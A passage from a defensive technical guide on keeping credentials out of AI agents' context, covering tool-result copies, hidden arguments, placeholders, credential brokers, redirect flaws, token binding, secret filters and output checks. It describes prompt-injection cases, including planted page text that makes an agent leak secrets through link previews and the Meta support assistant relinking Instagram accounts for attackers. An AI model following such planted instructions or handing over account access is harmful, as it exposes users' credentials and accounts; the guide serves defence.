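One product can contain all of these. *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026), an outside developer's reading of the extension's source code, reports that the extension connects through the debugging protocol and has separate tools for taking screenshots, running page scripts, and reading console messages and network requests. The description of the network tool doesn't establish that its results include headers, so the list of tools alone doesn't show that cookies reach the model. A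 developer can check a particular version by logging in to a test site and searching the saved tool results for the cookie.

Google offers coding agents a more direct route to request data. Chrome for Developers' *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes how an agent can connect to a browser the user already has open and investigate a failed request that the user selects. The agent reuses the browser's logins, which helps because many faults appear only after login. The user must first turn on remote debugging and then approve each connection in a dialog, and Chrome displays a banner while the connection lasts. Each approval covers the whole connection, so the user isn't prompted again for each request the agent reads.

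If the user doesn't choose this option, the software starts a separate Chrome profile without the user's existing logins. But according to the settings reference from Chrome for Developers, the network tools are on by default and redaction of sensitive headers is off. With those defaults, a developer who asks the agent why a logged-in request failed should assume that the session cookie may enter the context. Chrome DevTools warns in its notes on the software that connected agents can inspect any data in the browser.

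### One tool result and its copies

Suppose that the shop's order tool forwards the customer's cookie to the order system and returns the whole response object to the model. In many programming libraries that object also includes the request that produced it. Here is an invented example:

```
{
  "status": 200,
  "url": "https://orders.example.com/77103?key=INVENTED-API-KEY",
  "request_headers": {
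    "Cookie": "session=INVENTED-SESSION-VALUE",
    "User-Agent": "ShopTool/3.1"
  },
  "response_headers": {
    "Content-Type": "application/json",
    "Set-Cookie": "session=INVENTED-SESSION-VALUE; HttpOnly"
  },
  "body": {
    "order": 77103,
    "state": "shipped",
    "expected": "Thursday",
    "email": "customer@example.com",
    "tracking_link": "https://parcels.example.com/INVENTED-LINK-TOKEN"
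  }
}
```

The customer has asked only when the order will arrive.

| Field | Does the model need it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | No | The tool's code can check whether the call worked |
| `url` | No | Contains the shop's API key |
| `Cookie` | No | Gives access to the customer's session |
| `User-Agent` | No | Only names the program that made the request |
| `Content-Type` | No | The tool's code uses it to read the body |
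| `Set-Cookie` | No | Contains the session cookie again |
| `order` | Yes | Identifies the order if the customer has several |
| `state` | Yes | Tells the customer that the parcel is on its way |
| `expected` | Yes | Answers the question |
| `email` | No | The customer knows it, and the answer doesn't depend on it |
| `tracking_link` | Not for this question | Opens the parcel page for anyone who has the link |

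The model needs three of the eleven fields. It answers "Your order should arrive on Thursday", and nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

Before this call, only the customer's browser and the shop's session database stored the cookie. (The order system also receives it but doesn't need to keep it.) Suppose the shop saves each conversation so it can resend it, logs every model request for debugging, and copies finished conversations into the agent's memory. Suppose also that the model provider keeps requests for a while, depending on the contract. The conversation history, debugging log, agent's memory and provider's records now hold the cookie too, so six places store it instead of two.

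The number of copies grows faster. If the customer asks three more questions that need no tools, the server sends the object to the model four times, once for the original answer and once for each new question. The object contains the cookie twice, so the debugging log and the provider's records each hold eight copies. Adding the two in the conversation history and the two in memory makes 20 new copies, even though the model never needed or mentioned the cookie.

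Any of these copies can spread further. The model may pass part of one tool's result to the next tool, a risk that *AgentRaft* (2026) calls data over-exposure. Memory can bring the cookie into a later conversation, possibly while the cookie is still valid. Trail of Bits found that the coding programs Cursor and Windsurf, at least in the versions it tested in 2025, kept conversation logs on users' computers in files that any account on the machine could read. Snyk describes a skill that exports such logs as a document for sharing without removing secrets.

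Copies of credentials can end up in published software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Lakera about the "allow always" option, which lets a developer approve a command permanently. Claude Code saves the approved command, including any credential in it, in a hidden file in the project. If the developer publishes the project without excluding that file, the credential is published too. Deleting the original may do little to fix the leak. After developers removed credentials from skills that Chen and colleagues had reported, the same credentials remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made of the projects.

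## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

Deleting every copy of a leaked credential is hard, so it is better to keep credentials out of the model's context. OWASP advises against putting API keys or similar data in the system prompt and recommends moving them to systems that the model doesn't directly access. The agent still has to make authenticated calls, so other software must add the credential after the model decides what to do. That software can be the tool's code, the program that runs the agent, or a separate component on the network. Fewer mistakes can expose the credential if it is kept further from anything the agent controls.

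### Arguments that the application supplies

A tool is a function with arguments, and the model normally fills in all of them. A developer can instead leave the model only the arguments it has to choose and have the application supply the rest. The shop's order lookup might look like this:

```
Description sent to the model:    get_order(order_number)
Function on the shop's server:    get_order(order_number, session)
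```

When customer 5510 asks about order 77103, the call proceeds as follows.

1. The server looks up the customer's session and creates an object in its own memory that holds the customer number and a token for the order system.
2. It sends the model the question and the tool description, which mentions only the order number.
3. The model writes a call to `get_order` with the number 77103.
4. The agent framework, the library that runs the model's tool calls, starts the function and adds the session object as the second argument.
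5. The function uses the token to query the order system, checks that the order belongs to customer 5510, and returns the order number, the state and the expected date.

This protects the customer number as well as the token. The model has no field for a customer number, so if a customer gets it to request someone else's order, the check in step 5 rejects the request.

At least two current frameworks offer this feature. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, a developer adds a parameter called `ToolRuntime` to a tool. The framework fills it in when the tool runs and leaves it out of the description that the model receives. LangChain's *InjectedToolArg* documents a marker that does the same for a single argument. OpenAI's *Context management*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK, describes a local object that every tool can read and that the library doesn't send to the model.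 (OpenAI calls this object "context" too, although it is separate from the text that the model receives.)

LangChain keeps data for a single run, such as session details, separate from the conversation's state, which an application may save along with the message history. A token belongs with the run data. Better still, the tool can fetch the token from a secret store when needed, so that fewer parts of the program hold it.

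Hiding an argument from the model doesn't hide what the tool returns. In OpenAI's own example, a tool reads the user's name from the hidden object and includes it in the sentence it returns to the model. That is harmless for a name, but a tool that returned the whole session object would expose the token. One careless line of code could do this in LangChain, which converts an object that a tool returns into text for the model. The design also assumes that the agent can't run its own code in the same process, since that code might be able to read the token from memory.

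### Placeholders that software replaces

Hidden arguments don't suit an agent that writes its own web requests or fills in forms on many sites, because the developer can't write a tool for every request or form in advance. Such an agent can use a placeholder, a name that stands for the credential. The model writes the name, and the software that carries out the action replaces it with the real value.

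Browser Use, a framework for agents that operate a browser, offers this. Suppose the shop's agent has to log in to a parcel company's website to check on order 77103.

1. The developer stores the password under the name `parcel_password` and ties it to the parcel company's domain. The model receives only the name.
2. The agent opens the login page, and the model writes a command to type `parcel_password` into the password field.
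3. Browser Use checks the address of the page, or of the embedded page, that will receive the keystrokes. It types the password only if the address matches the domain.
4. The site accepts the password and returns a session cookie, which the browser stores.
5. If the password appears in the text output that goes back to the model, Browser Use replaces it with its name.

The check in step 3 prevents a planted instruction from making the agent type the password into an attacker's page. Browser Use's *Sensitive data* describes a similar precaution for second factors. The developer stores the seed from which an authenticator app calculates its codes, and the software types only the current six-digit code. That code soon expires if it leaks, but a thief who had the seed could keep generating new ones.

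Browser Use warns that this arrangement is "not a sandbox". The passwords are in the same process as the model's code, so that code can read them. A script can also read a password back from the field after the software has typed it. If the field displays its contents, the model may receive the password in a screenshot. Browser Use also warns that in its cloud service, placeholders keep a credential out of the task description but don't guarantee that the agent can't see it. Used this way, placeholders protect better against accidents than against an agent following an attacker's instructions.

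According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the password manager 1Password can fill in a login directly, so passwords and one-time codes never enter Claude's context. The agent can still read the pages behind the login, and LayerX's attack required only that access.

Software can also make the substitution outside the agent's process. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, puts a placeholder in the environment variable where a script would expect to find the API key. The script uses it like any other key, and a separate proxy replaces it just before the request leaves:

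```
The agent's script sends:     Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER-ORDERS
The order system receives:    Authorization: Bearer INVENTED-TOKEN
```

If the script prints its environment variables, it prints only the placeholder. The developer must also list the exact hosts that may receive each secret, and OpenClaw never substitutes a secret that has no hosts listed. This is stricter than Browser Use's cloud service, where permission for a hostname also covers its subdomains, so an outsider who can put a page on one of those subdomains could receive the secret.

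OpenAI has a related feature for the hosted containers in which its models run commands. *Class*, a reference page for OpenAI's Ruby library, lists a setting that contains a secret's name, its value and the domain for which to inject it. These containers have no outbound network access until the customer turns it on and lists the permitted domains.

Even an exact list of permitted hosts leaves a gap, because some of those hosts publish what they receive. For example, if a placeholder stands for a GitHub token, an attacker could plant an instruction for the agent to post the placeholder as a public comment. Because GitHub is a permitted host, a proxy that replaces placeholders anywhere in a request would put the real token in the published comment. OpenClaw's proxy replaces placeholders in request bodies, addresses and headers. Replacing them only in the header where the service expects the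 token would close this gap.

### Credential brokers

With a credential broker, the agent doesn't even need a placeholder. It names a connection, and the broker adds the credential in the place an administrator chose beforehand, so the agent can't control where the credential goes. The call for order 77103 might look like this:

1. An administrator stores the token in the broker, along with the order system's address and the header in which the token belongs.
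2. The model writes a script that asks for order 77103 through a connection called `orders`. Neither the script nor the sandbox contains the token.
3. The request leaves the sandbox and reaches the broker, which checks that this agent may use `orders` and that the destination is `orders.example.com`.
4. The broker adds the Authorization header and sends the request to the order system.
5. The order system answers the broker, which passes the answer to the sandbox without the headers of the request.

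The broker can enforce its checks only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Improving coding agent harness* (joe-b-security, 2026) describes a home-made broker for a coding agent. The agent will not start with secrets unless the operating system blocks outgoing traffic from the sandbox except to the broker, because otherwise the model could contact the service directly.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a commercial broker called Corvic Security Vault. They ran 16 probes in seven control domains, including their search of the sandbox for credentials. All 16 had the security outcome they had written down in advance. They ran one experiment with a connection to GitHub and another with a connection to FRED, the economic data service.

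A sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing, so the researchers needed a positive control, a call that ought to succeed, and their call to GitHub did succeed. For negative controls, they sent requests to sites that should not receive a credential. Three were echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. OpenAI's service rejected a request for lack of authentication even while the GitHub connection was active, which suggests the broker did not attach the GitHub token to requests for other sites.

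The FRED connection failed because its configuration put the API key in a header instead of the address. The researchers scored this separately from the 16 security outcomes because nothing leaked. The failure shows that an administrator can store a credential safely and still configure it wrongly. It also weakens the FRED half of the experiment, though not the GitHub half. Since no call to FRED succeeded, the clean results from the echo services in the FRED half don't prove that the broker withheld a working credential.

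The researchers tested their own company's product, chose the probes by hand and did not repeat them to measure variation. They searched for credentials using known patterns, which can miss unfamiliar formats. They did not test redirects, browser tools or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over. Such a service could send the credential back in its response. A service that has not been compromised could do the same by repeating the request's headers in an error message, so a broker should remove the credential from responses too.

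### Why redirects matter

A redirect response tells a program to repeat its request at another address. Software that checks only the first address may send the credential to the second. AutoGPT, a platform for agents that run continuously, had this flaw before version 0.6.1.

The official GitHub advisory in NIST's *CVE-2025-31491 Detail* attributes the vulnerability to how AutoGPT handled redirects. AutoGPT sent web requests through its own wrapper code around a standard Python library. The wrapper stopped the library from following redirects and followed them itself. When a redirect led to a different site, the wrapper sent the request again without removing the Authorization header or the cookies.

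The advisory uses the example of AutoGPT's GitHub tool and a hypothetical open redirect on GitHub, a flaw that lets a GitHub link forward visitors to any site. An attacker who got the agent to request such a link would receive the GitHub token on their own server. The model would never handle the token, and the link would pass a check for `api.github.com`. The advisory doesn't mention any real attack, but OSV's *CVE-2025-31491* (2025) lists the severity as 8.6 out of 10.

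A broker is safest when it refuses redirects and returns an error. Some services need redirects, for example to send download requests to a separate file server. For these services, the broker has to check each redirect as if it were a new request and drop the credential whenever the host changes.

### Scope, lifetime and binding

Users will keep pasting credentials into chats, and developers will keep printing them by mistake, so it is worth limiting what a thief could do with one. The most direct way is to narrow its scope, the set of actions it permits. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and a separate token for each user instead of a shared administrator's token. If the shop's lookup tool uses a token that can only read customer 5510's orders, a thief who steals it learns only what that customer bought.

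A shorter lifetime also limits the damage by giving a thief less time to use a leaked token. If a token leaks at a random moment in its life, a 15-minute token has on average seven and a half minutes left, while a 30-day token has 15 days. How much this helps depends on how quickly the thief acts. In the OpenHands attack, the token reached the attacker's server as soon as the chat window tried to load the image, and a program waiting there could have used a token of either lifetime immediately. Fifteen minutes is enough to download a customer's orders or, if the scope allows it, to create another credential that lasts longer.

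A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it an hour later in a shared transcript or a week later in a debugging log, whereas a longer-lived token that is still valid gives them full access. Many copies end up in logs, saved conversations and an agent's memory, and a short lifetime makes most of them useless before anyone finds them. It also reduces the harm when a service cannot revoke a token early.

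Short-lived tokens need to be renewed during a long task. The broker can hold the refresh token and request a new access token every 15 minutes. The refresh token should never enter the sandbox.

Binding ties a credential to a private key, so a copy is of little use on another machine. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes DBSC, Google's way of doing this for browser sessions. Chrome creates a pair of keys in the computer's security hardware and gives the website the public one. The website then issues short-lived session cookies, and before replacing one it requires Chrome to prove that it still has the private key. The hardware doesn't export that key, so a thief who copies a cookie can use it only until it expires.

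The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, discusses DBSC alongside Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a method for protecting the tokens that programs use. The program signs a short statement about each request with its private key, and the server rejects a token that arrives without a valid signature. If a broker holds the key, an attacker who finds the token in a tool result can't use it without also getting a valid signature.

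DBSC is now in ordinary use, but many sessions still lack it. Google announced its public availability for Chrome 146 on Windows in April 2026. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that it was generally available on Windows and on by default for users of Workspace, Google's office software. A gradual rollout on macOS began with Chrome 147. Helme reports in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that his own Mac was in a comparison group where Google had switched off key creation. The W3C specification, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), is a first public draft.

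A website must also add support on its own servers. If either the site or the browser lacks it, the session continues with an ordinary cookie. Helme was introducing DBSC at Report URI, a web security service, and had reached 10% of its users in August 2026. His *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two faults that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything appeared to work. Someone investigating a leaked cookie should therefore check whether that session was bound. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft at Google with binding, but give no figures.

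DBSC also offers little protection from an agent that operates the user's own browser. According to Chromium's *Intent to Ship*, DBSC is meant to force malware to act on the victim's device, where defenders can detect it more easily. A browser agent already acts on that device, and if it follows a planted instruction, Chrome will renew the cookies for it as it would for the user.

### Misusing access without a secret

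An agent that holds no credential can still do anything its tools allow. Kenney and colleagues scored several threats out of 25, before and after adding a broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the reasoning is sound, because a broker adds a token to every permitted request, including harmful ones.

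Attackers exploited this kind of access at Meta in spring 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that instructions were circulating on Telegram for taking over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. In a video the hackers released, the attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home, requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which let the attacker reset the password.

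The accounts affected that weekend included those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story, also named Sephora's. Meta did not answer Krebs's questions about the video, but a spokesman said publicly that the company had resolved the issue. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* said attacks reportedly continued after that announcement. Much of what is known about the method comes from the attackers, who said it failed on accounts with multi-factor login.

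None of the designs for hiding credentials would have prevented this. According to the attackers, the assistant got Meta's systems to issue a new code and send it to the wrong person, rather than revealing an existing secret. The weakness was that a request in the chat could change where the code was sent.

Account recovery is harder to protect than the shop's order lookup, because someone who has lost their password has no session to check. The server has to verify their identity another way, for instance by sending a code to the email address or phone number already on the account. The tool that adds a new address should run only after the server has received the correct code. The model can explain the procedure and pass the code along, but users can't talk it into skipping the check, because the server performs it.

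OWASP recommends making such checks in deterministic, auditable code. Where tasks need different levels of access, it recommends separate agents, each with only the permissions its task requires. For example, an assistant that answers questions about privacy settings doesn't need a tool that changes email addresses.

Kenney and colleagues say a check outside the model should examine the destination, the type of request, the exact path, the user's permissions and the volume of requests. At the shop, this check could let an agent read one order for the logged-in customer but stop it from reading 500 in a minute. They also recommend human approval for actions such as deleting data, transferring money and changing someone's privileges. The approval screen should display the details the server will act on, such as the account and the new email address. If it displays the model's summary instead,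 a planted instruction can change what the person thinks they are approving.

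## Removing secrets from what the model reads

Brokers and hidden arguments keep the agent's own credentials away from the model, but other credentials can still arrive in error messages, web pages, download links and users' messages. A filter on the server can remove many of these before the text enters the model's context. It should run before the server saves the conversation or writes a debugging log, so that those copies don't contain the secret either. It also has to cover error messages, which a tool may pass on unfiltered even if it cleans its successful responses. If the filter crashes, the server should send the model a short error instead of the raw text.

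A developer can pass the model only named fields, drop sensitive headers, remove credentials known to be live, or remove strings that look like credentials. The first two methods require data with a known structure, but the last two search the text itself, so they work on any text, including what a user types.

### Passing only named fields

With an allow-list, the developer names the fields that the model may receive, and the code discards everything else. The shop's order lookup would pass the order number, the status and the expected date. A prompt template would insert the customer's first name and language instead of the whole customer record.

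An allow-list blocks any credential in a field it doesn't name, even one nobody knew was there. If the order system's next version adds a field called `debug_token`, the model won't receive it. A list of fields to remove would let the new field through until somebody noticed. But the allow-list has to name the innermost fields, because allowing `body` allows everything inside it.

An allowlist of fields misses a secret inside an allowed field. The main danger is free text, such as a delivery note or an email subject. For the other fields, checking the format of each value helps. If the order must be a whole number, the state must be one of six words, and the expected date must be a date, none of these fields can hold a token.

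An allow-list stops the agent from answering questions that need fields the developer didn't foresee. A customer who asks which address a parcel is going to gets no answer until someone adds that field, and after a few such complaints the developer may be tempted to allow the whole object. Web pages and command output have no fields to choose from, so they need another method.

### Dropping sensitive headers

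An agent investigating why a page won't load needs to inspect web traffic, including some headers. For this agent, the filter can remove the headers that usually hold credentials, mainly `Cookie`, `Set-Cookie` and `Authorization`. Header names aren't case-sensitive, so the filter must treat `cookie` and `Cookie` alike.

This catches session cookies and bearer tokens in their standard places. It misses credentials in headers that a service has named itself, such as `X-Api-Key`, and everything outside the headers. It also makes login faults harder to investigate, because the agent can't tell whether the browser sent a cookie at all. Removing only the value avoids most of that problem:

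```
Before:  Set-Cookie: session=INVENTED-SESSION-VALUE; HttpOnly; Max-Age=3600
After:   Set-Cookie: session=[removed]; HttpOnly; Max-Age=3600
```

The agent can still work out that the site set a cookie called `session` and that it lasts an hour.

The Chrome DevTools server, which lets coding agents inspect a browser, has a redaction option called `--redactNetworkHeaders`. Google's documentation lists it as off by default. The Chrome DevTools documentation describes it as redacting "some of the network headers considered sensitive", but neither document names those headers. A developer who turns the option on should log in to a test site, have the agent fetch a request and check which header values were redacted.

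The option covers network headers, so it probably won't stop a script from reading a cookie in the page. Google provides separate settings that turn off script execution and the network tools. The server's "slim" mode is not a substitute for these settings, because one of the three tools it keeps runs scripts.

People can export Chrome traffic by hand as a HAR file. They might attach this recording of requests and responses to a bug report. Chromium's *[network] Export sanitized HARs by default* describes a change that leaves the `Cookie`, `Set-Cookie` and `Authorization` headers out of these files by default. Users who want the headers must first turn on a setting.

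Playwright, Microsoft's browser automation software, also has a server for agents. According to Playwright's *Network & Mocking*, one tool lists the requests a page has made and another returns the headers and bodies of a chosen request. Both are always available, and their documentation mentions no header redaction. It describes a way to remove the `Cookie` and `Authorization` headers from outgoing requests, but the website then doesn't receive them either and would normally treat the browser as logged out.

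### Tokens in links and page bodies

Header redaction does not remove secrets from URLs. Playwright's request list gives the URL of every request it includes, so an agent can receive a key in a URL without asking for any headers. Some headers also contain URLs. The `Location` header tells the browser which URL to load next, and during a login that URL may include a one-time code that the application exchanges for a token.

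Tools that read pages can also pass on links. According to sshh12, version 1.0.56 of Claude's Chrome extension has one tool that puts a page's full address above the page's text and another that includes the addresses of the page's links in its output.

The simplest filter for links removes everything after the question mark. This removes the signature from a download link, but also the page number from a list of search results and the product number from some shops' pages. Keeping a few harmless parameters, such as `page` and `lang`, partly solves this problem. The filter still misses tokens in the path, such as the one in the shop's parcel-tracking link.

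A more thorough filter keeps the address on the server and gives the model a label such as `link-1`, much like the placeholders used for passwords. The model writes the label in its reply, and the server replaces it with the real link for the customer. The label alone doesn't show where the link leads, so it helps to include the site's name beside it.

Bodies are harder to filter because they contain the information the agent needs. A login service returns new tokens in its response body, but an allow-list can leave them out. A web page may have tokens in its scripts and hidden form fields, and a tool can keep these from the model by passing on only the visible text. But some pages, such as a settings page where a developer has just created an API key, display credentials in that text.

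A filter that searches text will miss secrets in a screenshot of that settings page. Anthropic warns that Claude in Chrome's screenshots capture whatever is visible in the tabs it is working in, and that this content becomes part of the conversation. Playwright's *Configuration* lists a setting that omits images from responses, which suits an agent that can do its job from text alone.

### Matching known live values

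The shop's server already has some strings that must never reach the model, including the customer's session cookie and the token for the order system. It can search each text for those strings and replace them with a marker such as `[removed: session cookie]`.

This catches a known credential anywhere in the text, whatever its format. A long random value almost never turns up by chance, so false alarms are rare.

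Searching for a list of known secrets misses credentials that aren't on the list, such as a key the user has pasted, a token from another company, or possibly a cookie that a site has only just issued. It also misses known values that software has encoded, shortened or split. The filter can look for common encodings too. Base64, a widely used one, converts three bytes at a time, so the same token can be encoded in three ways depending on where it starts in the surrounding text. The filter has to look for all three, ignoring the characters at each end that depend on the neighbouring text.

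The server can also check for other customers' credentials by splitting the text into unbroken strings, hashing each one and looking for the result among the hashes of all live sessions and tokens. The filter therefore doesn't need a list of the credentials themselves. However, it matches only complete strings, so it misses a token with even one stray character attached.

The filter causes problems when secrets are short. If a customer's password is `summer`, the filter will remove that word from a weather forecast. The gaps it leaves can also reveal the secret. If the filter removes a customer's four-digit PIN, an attacker can paste in all 10,000 possible PINs and ask the agent which one is missing. Developers should use this method only for long random values and keep PINs out of the data in other ways.

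Playwright's agent server offers known-value matching. The developer puts the secrets in a file, and the server redacts matching plain text in tool responses. Playwright calls this "a convenience, not a security boundary". One limitation is that the developer writes the file before the agent logs in, so it can contain the password but not the session cookie that the website issues afterwards.

Playwright also had to extend the feature to the browser console, where pages write messages for developers. NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.77*, a copy of the release notes, lists a fix that redacts secrets in "console log artifacts". Bug0, which sells a testing service built on Playwright, dates the release to the last week of June 2026 in *Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs*. It says that until then a page could expose a listed password to the model by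 logging it, but the release notes confirm only the fix. Bug0 adds that the matching may still miss a secret that is Base64-encoded or split across two log lines.

### Matching patterns and randomness

A pattern filter looks for strings shaped like credentials. Many services give their keys a fixed prefix, which makes them easy to find. The word list that Chen and colleagues used to search agent skills included `sk-` for OpenAI, `AKIA` for Amazon's cloud service and `ghp_` for GitHub, along with the line that opens a private key file. A filter can recognise a signed JWT by its three encoded parts.

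Pattern matching catches credentials that are new to the server, so it is the main defence against keys that users paste into the chat. It misses anything without a distinctive format, including most passwords and many session cookies.

Randomness can help to find those. Scanners often measure it as entropy, using the share *p* of the string that each different character makes up:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

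The result is in bits per character. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, the word `password` scores 2.75, and a string in which 16 different characters appear equally often scores 4. A string of *n* characters can't score more than log₂ *n*, so even a random eight-character password scores at most 3, barely more than the word `password`. Scanners usually ignore short strings for this reason, so they miss short passwords.

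Many long, random-looking strings, such as file checksums, parcel numbers and code version identifiers, are not credentials. A session identifier and a code version identifier that are both written in hexadecimal digits will score about the same for randomness. Removing every such string would leave a coding agent unable to do much of its work and hide parcel numbers from the shop's customers. The filter can require a word such as "token" or "key" nearby, but then it misses unlabeled credentials.

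If a user's message seems to contain an API key, the chat window can hold the message and ask whether to remove the key before sending it, which lets the user correct false alarms. If the user needs help with the credential itself, such as finding out why a JWT doesn't work, the filter can remove only the signature. The model can still read the claims and check whether the token has expired, but any server that checks signatures will reject the stripped token.

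### One tool result before and after filtering

Suppose that a customer asks why order 77103 is late. The shop's tool returns this invented result:

```
{
  "status": 200,
  "request_headers": {
    "Cookie": "session=INVENTED-SESSION-VALUE",
    "Authorization": "Bearer INVENTED-TOKEN"
  },
  "body": {
    "order": 77103,
    "state": "delayed",
    "note": "Login failed for session INVENTED-SESSION-VALUE. Retried with key INVENTED-COURIER-KEY. Parcel is back at the depot.",
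    "label_link": "https://parcels.example.com/label?signature=INVENTED-SIGNATURE"
  }
}
```

After filtering, the model receives this:

```
{
  "order": 77103,
  "state": "delayed",
  "note": "Login failed for session [removed: session cookie]. Retried with key [removed: possible credential]. Parcel is back at the depot."
}
```

The allow-list named three fields, so it discarded both headers and the link with its signature. It had to let the note through because the note contained the answer. Known-value matching found the customer's cookie in the note. The note also contained the courier's key. The shop's server had no copy of that key to match, but the pattern filter found it because it was a long string after the word "key". Without that word, the courier's key might have reached the model.

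Using a different marker for each value helps the model follow what happened. In this case, it can tell that the second attempt used another credential. It can now answer that the parcel is back at the depot.

### How often an alert is right

Live credentials are rare in tool results, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million tool results contain a live token. A detector with 95% recall catches 950 of them, but with a false-positive rate of 0.5% it also flags 4,995 harmless results.

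| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a live token | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Contains no live token | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,945 alerts, or about 16%, are correct. If a person spent three minutes on each alert, checking them all would take nearly 300 hours. False alarms are less of a problem for an automatic filter, because each one only removes a string from an otherwise complete result. The 50 tokens the filter misses are a bigger problem.

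A stricter setting might cut the false-positive rate to 0.05% and the recall to 80%. About 62% of alerts would then be correct, but the detector would miss 200 tokens instead of 50. That could suit a team that reads every alert, but it is a poor choice for an automatic filter.

The share of correct alerts also falls as the rest of the system improves. If the developer adds a broker and allow-lists, and only 100 results in a million still contain a token, the original detector catches 95 of them and raises about 5,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its alerts are then correct.

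Chen and colleagues used a word search as a first step. It flagged 8,679 skills, but only about 6% of them turned out to leak credentials. The search also picked up harmless sentences telling users that they would need an API key. Yan and colleagues confirmed 96% of the flagged MCP servers that they checked by hand. Neither figure measures how accurate a secret scanner is on tool results, because the first counts every skill that mentions credentials and the second comes from program code, which shows where a value came from and where it goes.

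A developer therefore has to measure a filter on the agent's own data. Ordinary tool results are enough to estimate the false-positive rate, but they contain too few tokens to estimate recall well. At one token per thousand results, a sample of 2,000 would contain about two. A better test of recall is to insert several hundred fake tokens in the formats and places where real ones might appear, then count how many the filter removes.

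### Secret filters and attack classifiers

A secret filter looks for values that grant access. An attack classifier is a model trained to recognise text meant to manipulate an agent. Many products use attack classifiers, but they can't replace a secret filter, because a credential in a tool result usually isn't an attack. The late-order result contained two of the shop's credentials and one of the courier's but no hostile instruction, so even a perfect classifier would have passed it unchanged. A classifier would also find nothing hostile in a token that a script prints for debugging, which was the most common leak that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills.

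A filter that removes secrets can't replace an attack classifier, because an attack may contain no credentials. For example, a web page could tell the agent to email the user's order history to a stranger.

Anthropic describes two classifiers in Claude in Chrome, one that checks incoming content for injection attempts and another that checks each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, when the detectors find a likely attack, Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, check with the user. This warning doesn't remove credentials from the text.

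Neither Anthropic's two accounts nor sshh12's reading of the extension's code describes a step that removes secrets. Such a step may still exist, but it is safer for users to assume that Claude receives what is on the page. A filter would have to cover structured outlines, raw text and screenshots, since Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes tools that read a page in each of these forms.

Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeed against its current configuration in internal tests that combine known effective techniques. This rate is low, but it doesn't measure how often a credential enters the context during normal use. Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt independently had a 0.08% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give an attacker about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. A successful attack can't take a credential from the context if a secret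 filter has already removed it.

If an agent has both a secret filter and a classifier, the filter should run first. The classifier is often a separate model with its own records, which may hold another copy of any credential it receives. Anthropic notes that the automatic check on Claude's actions can receive the latest screenshot, and that the company can keep that screenshot in its record of the check.

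## Checking what the model sends out

In the earlier invented example, the filter caught 950 of 1,000 live tokens and let 50 through to the model. A check on what the model sends out can stop some of those 50 before they reach anyone else. It can also catch credentials that a developer left in the context for convenience.

### Exits other than the reply

A model only writes text, but the agent's software sends that text to many places. At the shop, a token could leak in six ways.

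| Exit | Example of a leak |
|---|---|
| Reply | The agent prints the token in the chat |
| Tool arguments | The agent puts the token in a search that another company's tool runs |
| Web addresses | The agent opens a page with the token after the question mark |
| Request bodies | The agent types the token into a form on a courier's website |
| Files | The agent saves the token in a report that the customer shares |
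| Messages to other services | The agent includes the token in an email or a support ticket |

A check on the visible reply misses data that leaves by other routes, and an attacker who plants instructions has no reason to use the reply. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any link in the chat. The preview puts the page's title, description and some of its text into the model's context. The researchers gave a small model, qwen2.5:7b, a secret in its context and asked it to summarise a page containing an instruction to send the secret to a server they controlled.

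The experiment varied where the instruction appeared on the page (one of four places), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent contacted the server in 423 of them (88.1%), but never in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply to the user looked normal.

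The conditions favoured the attacker because the model was small and had almost no developer instructions. A better-defended agent would probably leak less often, but its leaks could be just as hard to see in the reply, since the attacker uses the planted text to make the agent send a web request and the user still gets the summary.

Systems with several agents can also leak data through the messages between agents and their shared memory. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on tasks that involved private records, such as a patient's medical history. In runs with several agents, private data that the task didn't need appeared in the final output 27.2% of the time, and in the output, messages or shared memory 68.9% of the time. About 60% of the runs that leaked therefore had no such data in the final output, so checking only the output would miss them.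 The paper reports the share missed as 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between the two percentages, which makes it a share of all runs.

El Yagoubi and colleagues counted a message between two agents as a leak even if no outsider could read it. They also tested older models such as GPT-4o with personal data, so their leak rates may not hold for credentials in current agents. Their list of channels includes logs and saved files, which are easy to overlook. The AgentLeak test of *MAS-Guard* (2026), a newer protection for multi-agent systems, leaves out logs, saved files and shared memory.

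### Matching live credentials

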